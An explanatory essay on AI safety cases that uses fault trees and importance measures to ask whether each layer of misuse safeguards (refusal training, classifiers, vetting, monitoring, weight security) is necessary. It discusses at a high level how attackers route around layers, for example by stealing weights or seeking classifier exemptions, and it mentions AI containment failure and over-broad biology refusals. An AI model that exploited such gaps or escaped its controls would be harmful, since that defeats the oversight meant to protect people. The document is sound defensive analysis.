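# Showing that each component of an AI safety case is necessary

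## What does it mean for part of a safety case to be necessary?

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants and railways, and developers have begun to write them for frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. A safety case for an AI system usually relies on several safeguards (measures to prevent or limit harm) and often on several lines of reasoning about them. A reviewer who accepts the whole case may still want to know what each part contributes and whether the conclusion would hold without it. "Necessary" has at least four meanings here, and the same safeguard can be necessary in one sense but not in another.

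### What a safety case contains

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objective states what "safe enough" means, for instance that the yearly probability of an event with 1,000 or more deaths stays below one in ten million. The argument breaks the objective into smaller claims that together imply it. The evidence supports these claims and may include test results, mathematical models, expert judgement and records of procedures. The scope sets the conditions under which the argument holds, such as who has access to the system and which safeguards are running. The developer bears the burden of proof, because reviewers presume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

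In a worked example, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, imagine a developer whose AI assistant could help an amateur cause large-scale harm. The top claim is that the assistant does not raise the expected harm above a threshold. Three claims support it:

- The assistant can pose this risk only by helping novices along one known pathway.
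- Risk along that pathway stays below the threshold as long as the safeguards are in place and the developer follows set procedures.
- The safeguards will in fact stay in place and keep working.

More modest claims support the second one, for example that the red team (people paid to attack the safeguards as a test) is more competent on average than the novices it stands in for.

Safety cases come from British safety regulation. According to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), the UK nuclear industry adopted them in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. Regulators began to set goals and left operators to show how they had met them. Offshore oil and the railways followed after fatal accidents in the 1980s, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. Goal-based regulation no longer prescribes a list of safeguards, so the safety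 case itself must justify each one.

AI researchers usually take their definition of a safety case from the UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) quoted it in 2024 when it described its research on safety cases. By then Anthropic had included "affirmative cases" in its sketch of rules for more capable models, and Google DeepMind had made a red-teamed safety case one of its levels of protection. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) applies the same definition to misuse.

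Some safety engineers think AI developers have adopted the term "safety case" without much of the method behind it. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out that in aerospace the safety case develops with the design from the start, whereas most frontier AI safety cases justify a finished model at release. They warn of "paper safety", in which the document merely rubber-stamps a decision. The review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft had raised the same problem. A long list of safeguards that doesn't explain what each one does would be a sign of paper safety.

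### A typical stack against misuse

Developers call the safeguards around a system, taken together, a stack, and each safeguard in it a layer. A typical stack against misuse, for example by someone who wants help with a biological weapon, has five layers:

- Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests.
- Real-time classifiers, which are separate automated systems, scan requests and answers as they pass and block the dangerous ones.
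- User vetting checks people or institutions before they get access to the most sensitive capabilities.
- Monitoring and response covers the search for signs of misuse across conversations, the banning of accounts and the repair of weaknesses that attackers have found.
- Protection of the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, keeps thieves from running a copy of their own.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety document released with a model family in July 2026, describes all five. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) adds rewards for outsiders who report jailbreaks (techniques for getting round safeguards) and contracts with firms that watch black markets for them. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, the company's baseline already included refusal training and defences against opportunistic theft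 of the weights before it introduced stricter measures.

Attackers face different layers depending on their method. A user who types a harmful request has to get past both refusal training and the classifiers. Someone who steals the weights avoids the classifiers and account bans, because those run on the developer's computers.

### Sufficient together is not the same as needed

Developers normally use a safety case to argue that their safeguards are together sufficient. Buhl and colleagues require the claims in a safety case to "collectively imply" its objective. In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, AISI asks developers to document "evidence of sufficiency". Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI was preparing to replace that version by August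 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

Let R(S) be the estimated risk with the set of safeguards S in place, and let L be the highest risk that the developer accepts. The safeguards are sufficient if R(S) ≤ L. To show that a safeguard *i* is necessary for meeting the limit, the developer also has to show that R(S without *i*) > L. Evidence of sufficiency does not establish this. It can even count against it, because the further R(S) is below L, the more risk the removal of a safeguard can add without exceeding the limit.

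OpenAI's framework partly addresses individual safeguards. In it, OpenAI asks staff to list the plausible routes to severe harm, identify safeguards for each route, and decide how to measure each safeguard's efficacy and what threshold it should reach. These measurements can show that a safeguard works well, but it may still be unnecessary if another safeguard stops the same attempts.

### Why the question matters

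Each layer of protection has a downside. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with added monitoring for misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that go against what the model's developers or users intend. The monitoring covers all external use in which the model operates tools, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says it has a "significant compute cost". The company had also delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks while it strengthened and tested protections. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned users that the extra checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems.

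Wrongly refused requests are the drawback of safeguards that users notice most. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a classifier that sent almost all biology queries to a less capable model. An update in August 2026 cut these diversions by about 85 percent in the company's tests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defends the broad first version because the alternative was to delay the model's release by weeks or months. That choice was reasonable if the extra breadth prevented enough harm, but the announcement gives no figure for the change in risk. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report rejects extremely restrictive measures whose drawbacks are out of proportion to their benefits. To apply that rule to a single layer, the company needs to estimate what the layer adds to the others.

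The opposite mistake is to count on a layer that is doing nothing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. Any estimate that assumed the classifiers protected that traffic overstated its safety.

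### Safeguards, argument legs and evidence

A component can be any part of a safety case, and different kinds of components can be redundant in different ways. Removing a safeguard changes the system and may raise the risk, whereas removing an argument leg (a line of reasoning and evidence that supports a claim independently of other lines) changes only how much confidence a reader should have in the system.

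A developer might argue both that a model can't help with a weapon and that the safeguards would block such help if it could. Either argument could support the conclusion that the risk is low. If the developer deleted the second argument from the document but kept the safeguards running, nobody would be in more danger. And if the first argument is sound, the model needs no special safeguards against that harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* treats a lack of capability as a core argument that heightened protection isn't needed.

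In the example by Clymer and colleagues, the three claims under the top claim are joint premises rather than legs, so the argument fails if any of them is removed. The claim that the safeguards will stay in place is therefore necessary to the argument, even if the developer could switch off one of those safeguards without exceeding the threshold.

Evidence is redundant if a claim is just as well supported without it. For example, a second red-team exercise that uses the same attacks as the first may add little support. Evidence can also help answer one question but not another. AISI notes that red teams may attack all the safeguards together or individual components. If no red team defeats the combined safeguards, that is good evidence that they are sufficient, but it doesn't show which safeguard stopped the attacks.

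### Four senses of "needed"

An example with two layers of safeguards is enough to show how the four senses differ. Suppose attackers make 1,000 serious attempts a year. Refusal training alone would let through one attempt in 10, a classifier alone would let through one in 100, and the two fail independently. With both in place, one attempt in 1,000 gets through, so we expect one success a year. These figures, like those that follow, are illustrative.

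A safeguard is *strictly necessary* if the harm can happen when that safeguard alone fails, even though all the others work. Neither refusal training nor the classifier is strictly necessary when the two are paired, because an attempt has to get past both. If the classifier is instead paired with protection of the weights, both are strictly necessary, because a user who gets past the classifier doesn't need to steal the weights, and a thief can run the stolen model without the classifier. In fault tree terms, the failure of each of these two layers forms a minimal cut set (a smallest set of failures that together let the harm happen) with only one member.

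A safeguard is *necessary for the threshold* if the estimated risk without it exceeds the accepted limit. In the first stack, dropping refusal training raises the expected number of successful attempts from one to 10 a year, and dropping the classifier raises it to 100. With a limit of five a year, both layers are necessary for the threshold. With a limit of 20, only the classifier is. With a limit of 200, neither layer is necessary, although dropping both would let all 1,000 attempts succeed.

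A safeguard is *relevant* if, for at least one combination of the other safeguards working or failing, it determines whether the harm happens. Refusal training passes this weak test because it determines the outcome whenever the classifier has failed. The classifier fails the test if the only harm in question is misuse of stolen weights, because that harm can occur only when the protection of the weights has failed, and then the classifier is not there to prevent it.

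The *marginal contribution* of a safeguard is the risk without it minus the risk with it, all else unchanged. Adding refusal training to the classifier prevents 10 − 1 = 9 successes a year, and adding the classifier to refusal training prevents 100 − 1 = 99. A safeguard's marginal contribution depends on which other safeguards are in place. With no classifier, refusal training would prevent 900 successes a year. The contribution may also be too small to measure. In a test with 100 attempts, evaluators would expect one success without refusal training and 0.1 with it, and could not tell the two apart.

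Evaluators can also measure a component's contribution by the effort it adds for attackers. Clymer and colleagues propose a main test in which the developer does not ban red-team members' accounts but adds time to their scores whenever a ban would have occurred. A separate team tests how hard it is to get past the identity checks and open a new account, to determine how much time to add. This gives account banning its own value in hours, and another model converts the total effort into an estimate of risk.

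The table applies all four tests to five cases. In the third, refusal training stops only attempts that the classifier would stop anyway. The fourth is a simplified version of Anthropic's practice of letting some vetted customers work without real-time classifiers. In it, ordinary accounts make 100 attempts a year, and the classifier lets one through. One malicious customer a year also applies for an exemption. Vetting is the only barrier on that route, and it stops nine in ten such applicants.

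| Layer and setting | Strictly necessary | Necessary for the threshold | Relevant | Marginal contribution (successes a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training beside a classifier, limit 5 | No | Yes | Yes | 9 |
| Refusal training beside a classifier, limit 20 | No | No | Yes | 9 |
| Refusal training that stops nothing the classifier misses, limit 20 | No | No | Yes | 0 |
| Vetting for exemption from the classifier, limit 5 | Yes | No | Yes | 0.9 |
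| Classifier, against misuse of stolen weights only | No | No | No | 0 |

Some of these senses imply others. In a stack that meets its limit, any layer that is necessary for the threshold has a positive marginal contribution, and any layer with a positive marginal contribution is relevant. The converses do not hold. Strict necessity also implies relevance, but it does not measure amounts, because it concerns what a single failure would permit, not how often anyone would exploit that failure.

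The result in the vetting example also depends on the words "all else unchanged". Without vetting, expected successes rise only from 1.1 to 2 a year, well within the limit of five, but this assumes that there is still only one malicious applicant. If people learned that anyone who asked would get an exemption, and ten malicious people applied, the expected number of successes would be 11, and vetting would be necessary for the threshold.

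## How do fault trees show which safeguards matter?

With two safeguards, an analyst can check every combination of working and failed safeguards by hand. Five safeguards have 32 combinations, and a real system may have more safeguards and several routes around them. Safety engineers therefore use a fault tree, a diagram that starts from one unwanted outcome and traces it back to the failures that could produce it. From the tree's structure alone, the analyst can identify which safeguards are relevant and which are strictly necessary. With a failure probability for each safeguard, the analyst can also calculate marginal contributions and check which safeguards are necessary to meet the threshold.

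American engineers first used fault trees in missile and aerospace programmes in the 1960s. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) report in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* that an early risk calculation for the Apollo programme gave an unacceptably low chance of taking astronauts to the Moon and back. The result discouraged NASA from using quantitative risk analysis until after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The nuclear industry adopted quantitative risk analysis after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Nicoletti, Hahn and Stoelinga (2022) note in *BFL* that US aviation and nuclear regulators require fault trees.

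### Building the tree from the top down

The analyst first chooses the top event, the outcome that the safeguards should prevent. It must be specific, and it must either happen or not happen. Stamatelatos and colleagues explain that engineers start from failure because it is easier to agree on than success. People may argue over whether a new aircraft is a success, but nobody disputes that a crash is a failure. For misuse, the top event might be that a malicious group gets a model's help in making a biological weapon. The analyst then asks what could directly cause this event, asks the same about each cause, and stops at basic events, the failures that need no further breakdown.

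Gates connect the events. The event above an OR gate occurs if any event below it occurs, and the event above an AND gate occurs only if all the events below it do. *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) illustrates both with the "fish doorbell" in Utrecht. An underwater camera films fish waiting at a canal lock. Members of the public watching online can ring a virtual doorbell to alert the lock operator, who can also watch the feed directly. The lock fails to open if the electricity fails OR the alert fails, and the alert fails only if the public AND the operator both miss the fish.

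The same two gates can describe layered AI safeguards. Suppose a developer protects a model with refusal training (R), a classifier (C), monitoring and response (M), vetting of customers who may use the model without the classifier (V), and security for the model weights (S). In the tree, each letter stands for that safeguard failing against one malicious group.

- The group gets the model's help (OR)
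  - Weight security fails (S)
  - The group misuses the developer's own service (AND)
    - Refusal training fails (R)
    - Monitoring and response fail (M)
    - No classifier stops the group (OR)
      - The classifier misses the harmful exchange (C)
      - Vetting lets the group work without the classifier (V)

Weight theft has its own branch because a thief avoids the classifier and the monitoring, and the example assumes that the thief can also train the refusals out of the stolen model. In the other branch, an exemption removes only the classifier, so the group still has to get past refusal training and monitoring. Written as a formula, the tree is:

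harm = S or (R and M and (C or V))

### Cut sets and path sets

A cut set is a combination of basic events that causes the top event. Of the 32 combinations in the example, 19 are cut sets, but most of them include failures that make no difference. For instance, if weight security fails, the harm occurs whether or not the classifier also fails. A cut set is minimal if removing any one failure leaves a combination that no longer causes the top event.

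To find the minimal cut sets, the analyst multiplies out the formula as in ordinary algebra. "R and M and (C or V)" becomes "(R and C and M) or (R and V and M)", which leaves three minimal cut sets:

{R, C, M}, {R, V, M} and {S}

Two analysts may draw different trees for the same system, but if the trees agree on which combinations of events cause the top event, they have the same minimal cut sets. Large industrial trees can have more than a million minimal cut sets. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, software then leaves out the sets whose probability falls below a cutoff, such as one in a trillion.

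A path set is the counterpart for prevention. It is a set of basic events whose prevention guarantees that the top event does not occur, and it is minimal if no smaller part of it would do. The example has three minimal path sets:

{S, R}, {S, M} and {S, C, V}

If weight security and refusal training both held, for instance, the harm could not occur whatever happened to the other three safeguards. Path sets are close to what developers try to show in a safety case. Each minimal path set is a group of safeguards that would prevent the harm if none of them failed, but would not be sufficient if any were removed. Real safeguards sometimes fail, so a developer may want more than one such group.

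Bozzano (2017), in *Causality and Temporal Dependencies in the Design of Fault Management Systems*, points out that a minimal cut set may produce the top event only under some further condition in the environment. For misuse, that condition is an attacker, so no harm follows if R, C and M all fail but nobody asks for anything harmful. The probabilities below therefore describe the risk from one malicious group that attempts misuse, and a developer would need to estimate separately how many such groups there are.

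### Reading relevance and strict necessity from the cut sets

Caltais and colleagues call a basic event critical in a given state of the system if the top event has not occurred but would occur if that basic event did. A basic event is relevant if it is critical in at least one state, which is the same test used for safeguards. A basic event is relevant exactly when it belongs to a minimal cut set.

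The classifier's failure, C, belongs to the minimal cut set {R, C, M}. If only R and M occur, there is no harm, because a minimal cut set causes harm only when all its failures occur. If the classifier also fails, the harm occurs. The classifier is therefore relevant, because there is a case where harm depends on whether it works.

For the converse, suppose that in some state, whether the harm occurs depends on whether the classifier works. The other failures in that state, together with the classifier's failure, form a cut set, and every cut set contains a minimal one. That minimal cut set must include the classifier's failure, because otherwise the other failures would cause the harm even if the classifier worked. The argument relies on the fact that further failures never undo the harm, a property engineers call coherence. Trees that use only AND and OR gates always have this property.

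Each of the five safeguards in the example appears in at least one minimal cut set, so all five are relevant. A safeguard is strictly necessary exactly when its failure is a minimal cut set by itself, and only weight security meets this condition. Weight security also appears in every minimal path set. This is true of every strictly necessary safeguard and of no others, because if one safeguard's failure is enough to cause the harm, no group of other safeguards can prevent it.

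An analyst can also put a safeguard in a fault tree where it has no effect on the result. Suppose someone describes the misuse of stolen weights as "the theft succeeds, or the theft succeeds and the classifier fails". This formula reduces to "the theft succeeds", so the classifier has no effect. Such patterns arise when an AND gate and an OR gate on the same path share an input. Caltais and colleagues found paths of this kind in only 10 of 54 real-world fault trees. Nicoletti and colleagues' logic for fault trees includes a test for "superfluous" events, which cannot affect the top event. A reviewer could run the same test on the safeguards in a safety case.

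### The same test in law and philosophy

Philosophers and lawyers reached much the same idea when they asked what makes one event a cause of another. In 1965 the philosopher J. L. Mackie considered a short circuit that starts a house fire. The fire also required flammable material nearby and the absence of a working sprinkler, so the short circuit was not enough on its own. Together these conditions were enough, and the short circuit was an indispensable part of them. Other sets of conditions could also have burned the house down. Mackie called the short circuit an INUS condition: an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition.

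A failure of refusal training fits this description. It is an indispensable part of {R, C, M}, which is sufficient for the harm, but it does not cause the harm alone. The harm could also occur without that set, through theft of the weights. A failure of weight security differs slightly because it is sufficient by itself. Mackie allowed for such cases by requiring a cause to be *at least* an INUS condition.

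Richard Wright, an American legal scholar, proposed a similar test for courts in 1985. An act counts as a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the harm. Lawyers call this the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". It handles cases where the usual "but for" test fails, which asks whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. If two people light fires that merge and destroy a house, and either fire would have destroyed it alone, the NESS test counts both people's acts as causes, whereas the "but for" test counts neither.

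The same kind of double failure can happen with AI safeguards. Suppose a group gets the same dangerous answer through an ordinary account and through one that is exempt from the classifier. Refusal training, monitoring, the classifier and vetting have all failed. If the classifier had worked, the group would still have got the answer through the exempt account, and if vetting had worked, it would still have got it through the ordinary one. An investigator who asked only the "but for" question could conclude that neither safeguard mattered and recommend dropping both. The NESS test counts both failures as causes, because each belongs to a minimal cut set whose members all occurred.

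An analyst uses a fault tree to find the combinations of failures that could cause harm in any possible scenario, whereas theories of causation, as Bozzano notes, pick out the causes in one given scenario. Caltais and colleagues connect the two through Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of causation, which has three versions. They prove that under two of the versions, every member of a minimal cut set that has fully occurred is a cause of the top event. Under the third, a cause is a smallest set of failures whose reversal would have prevented the harm. For the group with two accounts, this gives three causes: R alone, M alone, and C and V together. The third version is the most useful for deciding on repairs, because fixing the classifier without fixing the vetting would not have stopped this group.

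### Adding probabilities

Relevance and strict necessity are yes-or-no properties. To measure how much each safeguard contributes, the analyst assigns a probability to every basic event. This example uses invented probabilities of failure against the group: 0.5 for refusal training, 0.02 for the classifier, 0.3 for monitoring and response, 0.01 for vetting and 0.001 for weight security.

If the failures are independent, the probability of a minimal cut set is the product of its members' probabilities, and the sum over all the sets approximates the total risk:

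0.5 × 0.02 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.3 + 0.001 = 0.003 + 0.0015 + 0.001 = 0.0055

The products understate the risk if the same weakness tends to defeat several layers at once. The sum has the opposite error, because it counts some cases twice, such as those in which the classifier and the vetting both fail. The overlap is small here, and the exact risk is 0.00547. Stamatelatos and colleagues recommend a more accurate method once the sum exceeds 0.1. With lower-case letters for the five probabilities, the exact formula is:

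P = 1 − (1 − s) × (1 − r × m × [1 − (1 − c)(1 − v)])

To see what a safeguard contributes, the analyst sets its failure probability to 1 and recalculates the risk. Without refusal training the risk rises to about 0.0099, and without monitoring to 0.0159. Removing just the classifier or just the vetting raises it to 0.151, and without weight security the harm is certain. If the developer accepts a risk of at most 0.01, then monitoring, the classifier, vetting and weight security are each necessary for the threshold. Refusal training is relevant but not necessary for the threshold, because the risk stays just under 0.01 without it.

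That last result holds only by a small margin. If monitoring failed with probability 0.31 instead of 0.30, the risk without refusal training would be 0.0102, and refusal training would be necessary to meet the threshold. A developer is unlikely to know the failure rate of its monitoring that precisely, so it would need a much wider margin to justify dropping refusal training based on this calculation.

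### Three measures of importance

Reliability engineers summarise such calculations with importance measures. Let P be the risk with all safeguards in place, P(*i* fails) the risk when safeguard *i* fails for certain, and P(*i* works) the risk when it never fails. Three common measures are:

- Birnbaum importance = P(*i* fails) − P(*i* works)
- Fussell-Vesely importance = the total probability of the minimal cut sets that contain *i*, divided by P
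- Risk achievement worth = P(*i* fails) ÷ P

Engineers also state risk achievement worth as a difference, P(*i* fails) − P. In that form it is the safeguard's marginal contribution, and it is closely related to Birnbaum importance. If safeguard *i* fails with probability *q*, then P is a weighted average of the other two risks:

P = *q* × P(*i* fails) + (1 − *q*) × P(*i* works)

A safeguard's marginal contribution therefore equals (1 − *q*) times its Birnbaum importance. The Birnbaum importance is the difference the safeguard would make if it always worked, so it depends only on the rest of the stack. The factor (1 − *q*) is how often the safeguard works. Refusal training has a Birnbaum importance of 0.0089 and works half the time, so its marginal contribution is about 0.0045.

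| Safeguard | Chance of failure | Risk if it fails for certain | Risk achievement worth | Birnbaum importance | Fussell-Vesely importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training (R) | 0.5 | 0.0099 | 1.8 | 0.0089 | 0.82 |
| Monitoring and response (M) | 0.3 | 0.0159 | 2.9 | 0.0149 | 0.82 |
| Classifier (C) | 0.02 | 0.151 | 27.6 | 0.148 | 0.55 |
| Vetting (V) | 0.01 | 0.151 | 27.6 | 0.147 | 0.27 |
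| Weight security (S) | 0.001 | 1 | 183 | 0.996 | 0.18 |

The measures rank the safeguards in nearly opposite orders. Refusal training shares the highest Fussell-Vesely importance because 82 percent of the remaining risk comes from cut sets in which it fails, and a perfect version would remove that risk. Yet it has the lowest risk achievement worth because it already fails half the time, so losing it entirely would add relatively little risk. Weight security contributes little to the present risk because it rarely fails, but it has a high risk achievement worth because no other safeguard compensates when it does. Fussell-Vesely importance thus helps a developer decide which safeguard to improve, while risk achievement worth shows which loss would increase risk the most. Refusal training's Fussell-Vesely importance of 0.82 therefore does not prove that it is indispensable.

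Vetting covers only the few customers who ask for an exemption from the classifier, but losing it would be as bad as losing the classifier that scans everyone else's traffic, because each closes one way into the service and a malicious group needs only one. A developer that spends heavily on its classifier but grants exemptions carelessly may gain very little from the classifier.

Engineers use these measures to find weak points and to save money. Stamatelatos and colleagues report that in many past analyses, fewer than 20 percent of the basic events contributed more than 90 percent of the top event's probability. Some users of fault trees cut the resources they spent on a system by up to 40 percent without making the top event more likely.

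Such savings require some care, because each measure describes the loss of only one safeguard. If the risk limit is 0.02, the developer in the example could drop either refusal training or monitoring, but dropping both would raise the risk to 0.031. *PFL* (Nicoletti, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues, 2023) provides a formal language for such questions, in which an analyst can fix the probabilities of chosen events and recalculate the rest.

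### Where a fault tree can mislead

A fault tree contains only the routes to harm that its makers thought of. Stamatelatos and colleagues note that it covers only the faults the analyst considers realistic, not all possible failures. Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) warn in the US nuclear regulator's older *Fault Tree Handbook* that if the model is grossly wrong, a decision based on it will be too.

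The example tree has branches for ordinary customers, exempt customers and thieves, but none for traffic like that on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, which the company's biological-weapon classifiers did not cover. If there were a 5 percent chance that the group could reach the model through such a channel, where it would still face refusal training and monitoring, the total risk would be about 0.0127 instead of 0.0055. That is above the limit of 0.01 that the safeguards seemed to meet.

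Some harms also lack a clear top event. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that the barriers that matter depend on the pathway to harm, and that a gradual, permanent loss of human control may involve no single catastrophe. Smaller harms can raise a similar difficulty, because a fault tree treats each safeguard as either working or failing, but a model under attack may give a partly useful answer. The analyst then has to decide how useful an answer must be to count as a failure.

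A further weakness is that the failure probabilities can be very uncertain. Engineers prefer data from the same component in actual use and fall back on tests, similar components or general handbooks when they have none. Even the space shuttle analysis includes, in its sample data, an assumed failure rate for a safety disk with no recorded failures. The upper bound was 15 times the median and the lower bound was one-fifteenth of it, so the plausible range spanned a factor of 225.

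AI safeguards have a much shorter record. Clymer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the field had no systematic way to turn tests of misuse safeguards into risk estimates that could guide decisions, and they meant their own example to fill that gap. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) says that analyses of catastrophic AI risk usually handle uncertainty by discussing it or exploring several scenarios, and seldom model the probabilities explicitly.

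A test may also measure the wrong probability. The tree should use the chance that a safeguard fails at least once during a group's whole effort, but tests often measure the chance that it fails on a single request. If a classifier misses 2 percent of harmful requests and the misses are independent, a group that makes 100 attempts has an 87 percent chance of getting at least one through. If monitoring led to quick account bans, the group would make fewer attempts, so the classifier's chance of failing over the whole effort depends partly on the monitoring.

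Finally, a single point of failure is not always the most likely way for a system to fail. Barrère and Hankin (2020), in *Fault Tree Analysis*, developed a method for finding the most probable minimal cut set in a tree. In their example of a fire protection system, a lack of water has probability 0.001 and would disable the system by itself, but the most probable cut set is the failure of both fire sensors, with probability 0.02. Attackers, unlike machine parts, choose where to attack, and an attacker who knew the probabilities would look for the most probable cut set, however many parts had to fail.

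In the safeguard example, the most likely route is {R, C, M}, with probability 0.003. Suppose the group has time for only one route and chooses this one. The developer then makes the classifier ten times more reliable, which cuts the route's probability to 0.0003. The risk would fall by 90 percent if the group kept to its plan, but it falls by only half if the group adapts, because the group will seek an exemption instead and succeed with probability 0.0015. To estimate how much a safeguard reduces the risk from a group that adapts, the analyst has to predict which route the group would take instead.

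### Published fault trees for AI

No frontier developer appears to have published a fault tree for a system it has deployed. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) includes fault trees among the techniques for building risk scenarios, but the most detailed example for advanced AI is ten years old and concerns a hypothetical system. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, take as their top event a global catastrophe caused by an AI far more intelligent than humans. In their model, people first build a "seed AI" that can improve itself repeatedly. The catastrophe then requires six conditions, all joined by AND:

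- Self-improvement can in fact lead to superintelligence.
- Someone builds a seed AI.
- Attempts to contain the AI fail.
- Human attempts to make its goals safe fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting unsafely.

At this level of the tree, reliably preventing any one of the six would be enough, so no single safety measure is strictly necessary. Barrett and Baum assign no probabilities, because they consider many of the values highly uncertain.

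Barrett and Baum are also unsure about some of the gates. Developers might make an AI's goals safe through measures built in before it starts to improve itself, or through training while it does so. Barrett and Baum do not know whether one kind of measure is enough or both are needed, so they mark the gate "AND/OR?". Suppose each kind fails with probability 0.1, independently of the other. If either is enough, the goals are unsafe with probability 0.01, and dropping one kind raises this to 0.1. If both are needed, the probability is 0.19, and dropping one makes failure certain. An analyst could weight the two versions of the gate by their likelihood, as Barrett and Baum suggest. At even odds, the probability of unsafe goals is 0.10 with both kinds and 0.55 with only one. But whether each kind is strictly necessary or only a backup still depends on which gate is correct, which Barrett and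 Baum regard as one of the key uncertainties for research to resolve.

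## Can every layer be necessary in a system built with backups?

Frontier developers want their safeguards to back one another up. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says its members typically combine several measures as complementary layers instead of relying on one. Nuclear engineers call the same approach defence in depth. In *Defense in depth*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines it as using independent, redundant layers so that safety never depends on a single layer, however robust. A reviewer who asks a developer to prove that every layer is necessary therefore seems to be asking for a system without backups.

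### Strict necessity rules out backups

A system that survives any single failure has no strictly necessary safeguards. At the other extreme, every safeguard is strictly necessary, so any single failure allows the harm. Many systems lie in between, like the five-safeguard example above, where only weight security was strictly necessary.

Suppose five safeguards each fail independently with probability 0.01. If all five are strictly necessary, the harm becomes possible when any of them fails, which has a probability of 4.9 percent. If all five back one another up, the harm becomes possible only when all of them fail, which has a probability of one in ten billion. A developer who proves that a safeguard is strictly necessary has therefore found a weak point in the design. A second, separate control against theft of the weights would remove such a weak point, but then neither control would be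 strictly necessary.

Relevance, by contrast, is compatible with backups, because a backup matters whenever the other layers on its route have failed. But a layer can easily pass this test without being worth adding. If a route has ten layers that each fail one time in ten, the tenth is still relevant, even though it only reduces the risk from one in a billion to one in ten billion.

### A risk limit moves the conflict

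Necessity for the threshold is a more demanding test, but every layer in a system with backups can pass it. Suppose three layers guard a single route, each fails against a malicious group with probability 0.1, and the failures are independent. The developer accepts a risk of at most 0.005 per group. With all three layers the risk is 0.001, but removing any one raises it to 0.01, which is above the limit. Every layer is therefore necessary for the threshold, even though the failure of a single layer would not let the harm happen.

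More generally, if *n* layers guard the same route and each fails independently with probability *q*, all of them are necessary for the limit L when:

qⁿ ≤ L < qⁿ⁻¹

The conflict returns if the developer wants to stay within the limit even when one layer is down. That requires R(S without *i*) ≤ L for every safeguard *i*, which means no safeguard is necessary for the threshold. A fourth layer would keep the risk at 0.001 during an outage, but each of the four would then be unnecessary for the threshold.

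A developer can avoid this by accepting a higher limit for short periods. If a risk of 0.02 is acceptable while engineers repair a layer, the three-layer stack meets both limits, and every layer is still necessary to meet the normal limit. The developer could also apply the normal limit to the average risk over a year. One layer could then be down for about 162 days before the average exceeded 0.005. This assumes that malicious groups arrive evenly through the year. If they learned of the outage and waited for it, they would all face the weaker stack.

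Another option is to stop the service whenever a layer fails, but this works only if somebody notices. A classifier that crashes can set off an alarm, but one that misses a new kind of attack usually won't, and backups are most useful against failures that nobody notices.

Uncertainty about the failure rates also affects the answer. If each layer fails with probability 0.2, three layers leave a risk of 0.008, which is over the limit, and four leave 0.0016. The fourth layer is therefore unnecessary on the developer's best estimate but necessary on this more pessimistic one. Nuclear regulators have also had to decide whether to require protection that seems unnecessary on their best estimates.

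### Why nuclear plants have extra layers

The NRC's single-failure criterion requires important safety systems to work even if one component fails. *Application of the Single Failure Criterion to the Advanced CANDU Reactor (ACR)* (Nie, Stretch and colleagues, 2006) describes it as a measure of redundancy against random failures. *Draft Commission Paper on "Risk-Informed Alternatives to the Single Failure Criterion"* (2005), a letter from the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, says that searching for the worst single failure makes designers study weaknesses systematically and has generally led to robust designs. An AI developer who applied the criterion to the five-safeguard example would have to add a backup for weight security.

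To apply the criterion, engineers also have to decide what counts as one failure. The NRC's general design criteria, as reproduced by CustomsMobile in August 2026, still list the single failure of passive components, such as pipes, in fluid systems as unresolved. AI developers would face a similar question. If a classifier and a monitoring system use the same underlying model, a weakness in that model could count as one failure or two.

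The advisory committee found that the criterion did not always ensure reliability, because one cause can disable several components, support systems can fail, and people can make several mistakes. The NRC had therefore added separate rules, including one for a "station blackout", in which a plant loses its alternating-current power. The committee also found that the criterion could impose a burden with little benefit. When NRC staff modelled reduced redundancy in different systems, some reductions made core damage much more likely while others made almost no difference, and the effect on its frequency varied by a factor of 100.

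The staff considered replacing the criterion with a reliability target for each safety function, with more redundancy against frequent events than against rare ones. The committee agreed with the staff that it was too early to choose an alternative. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that the NRC has since proposed a broader overhaul of its reactor rules. It lists a more risk-based approach to earthquake design among the changes but does not mention the single-failure criterion.

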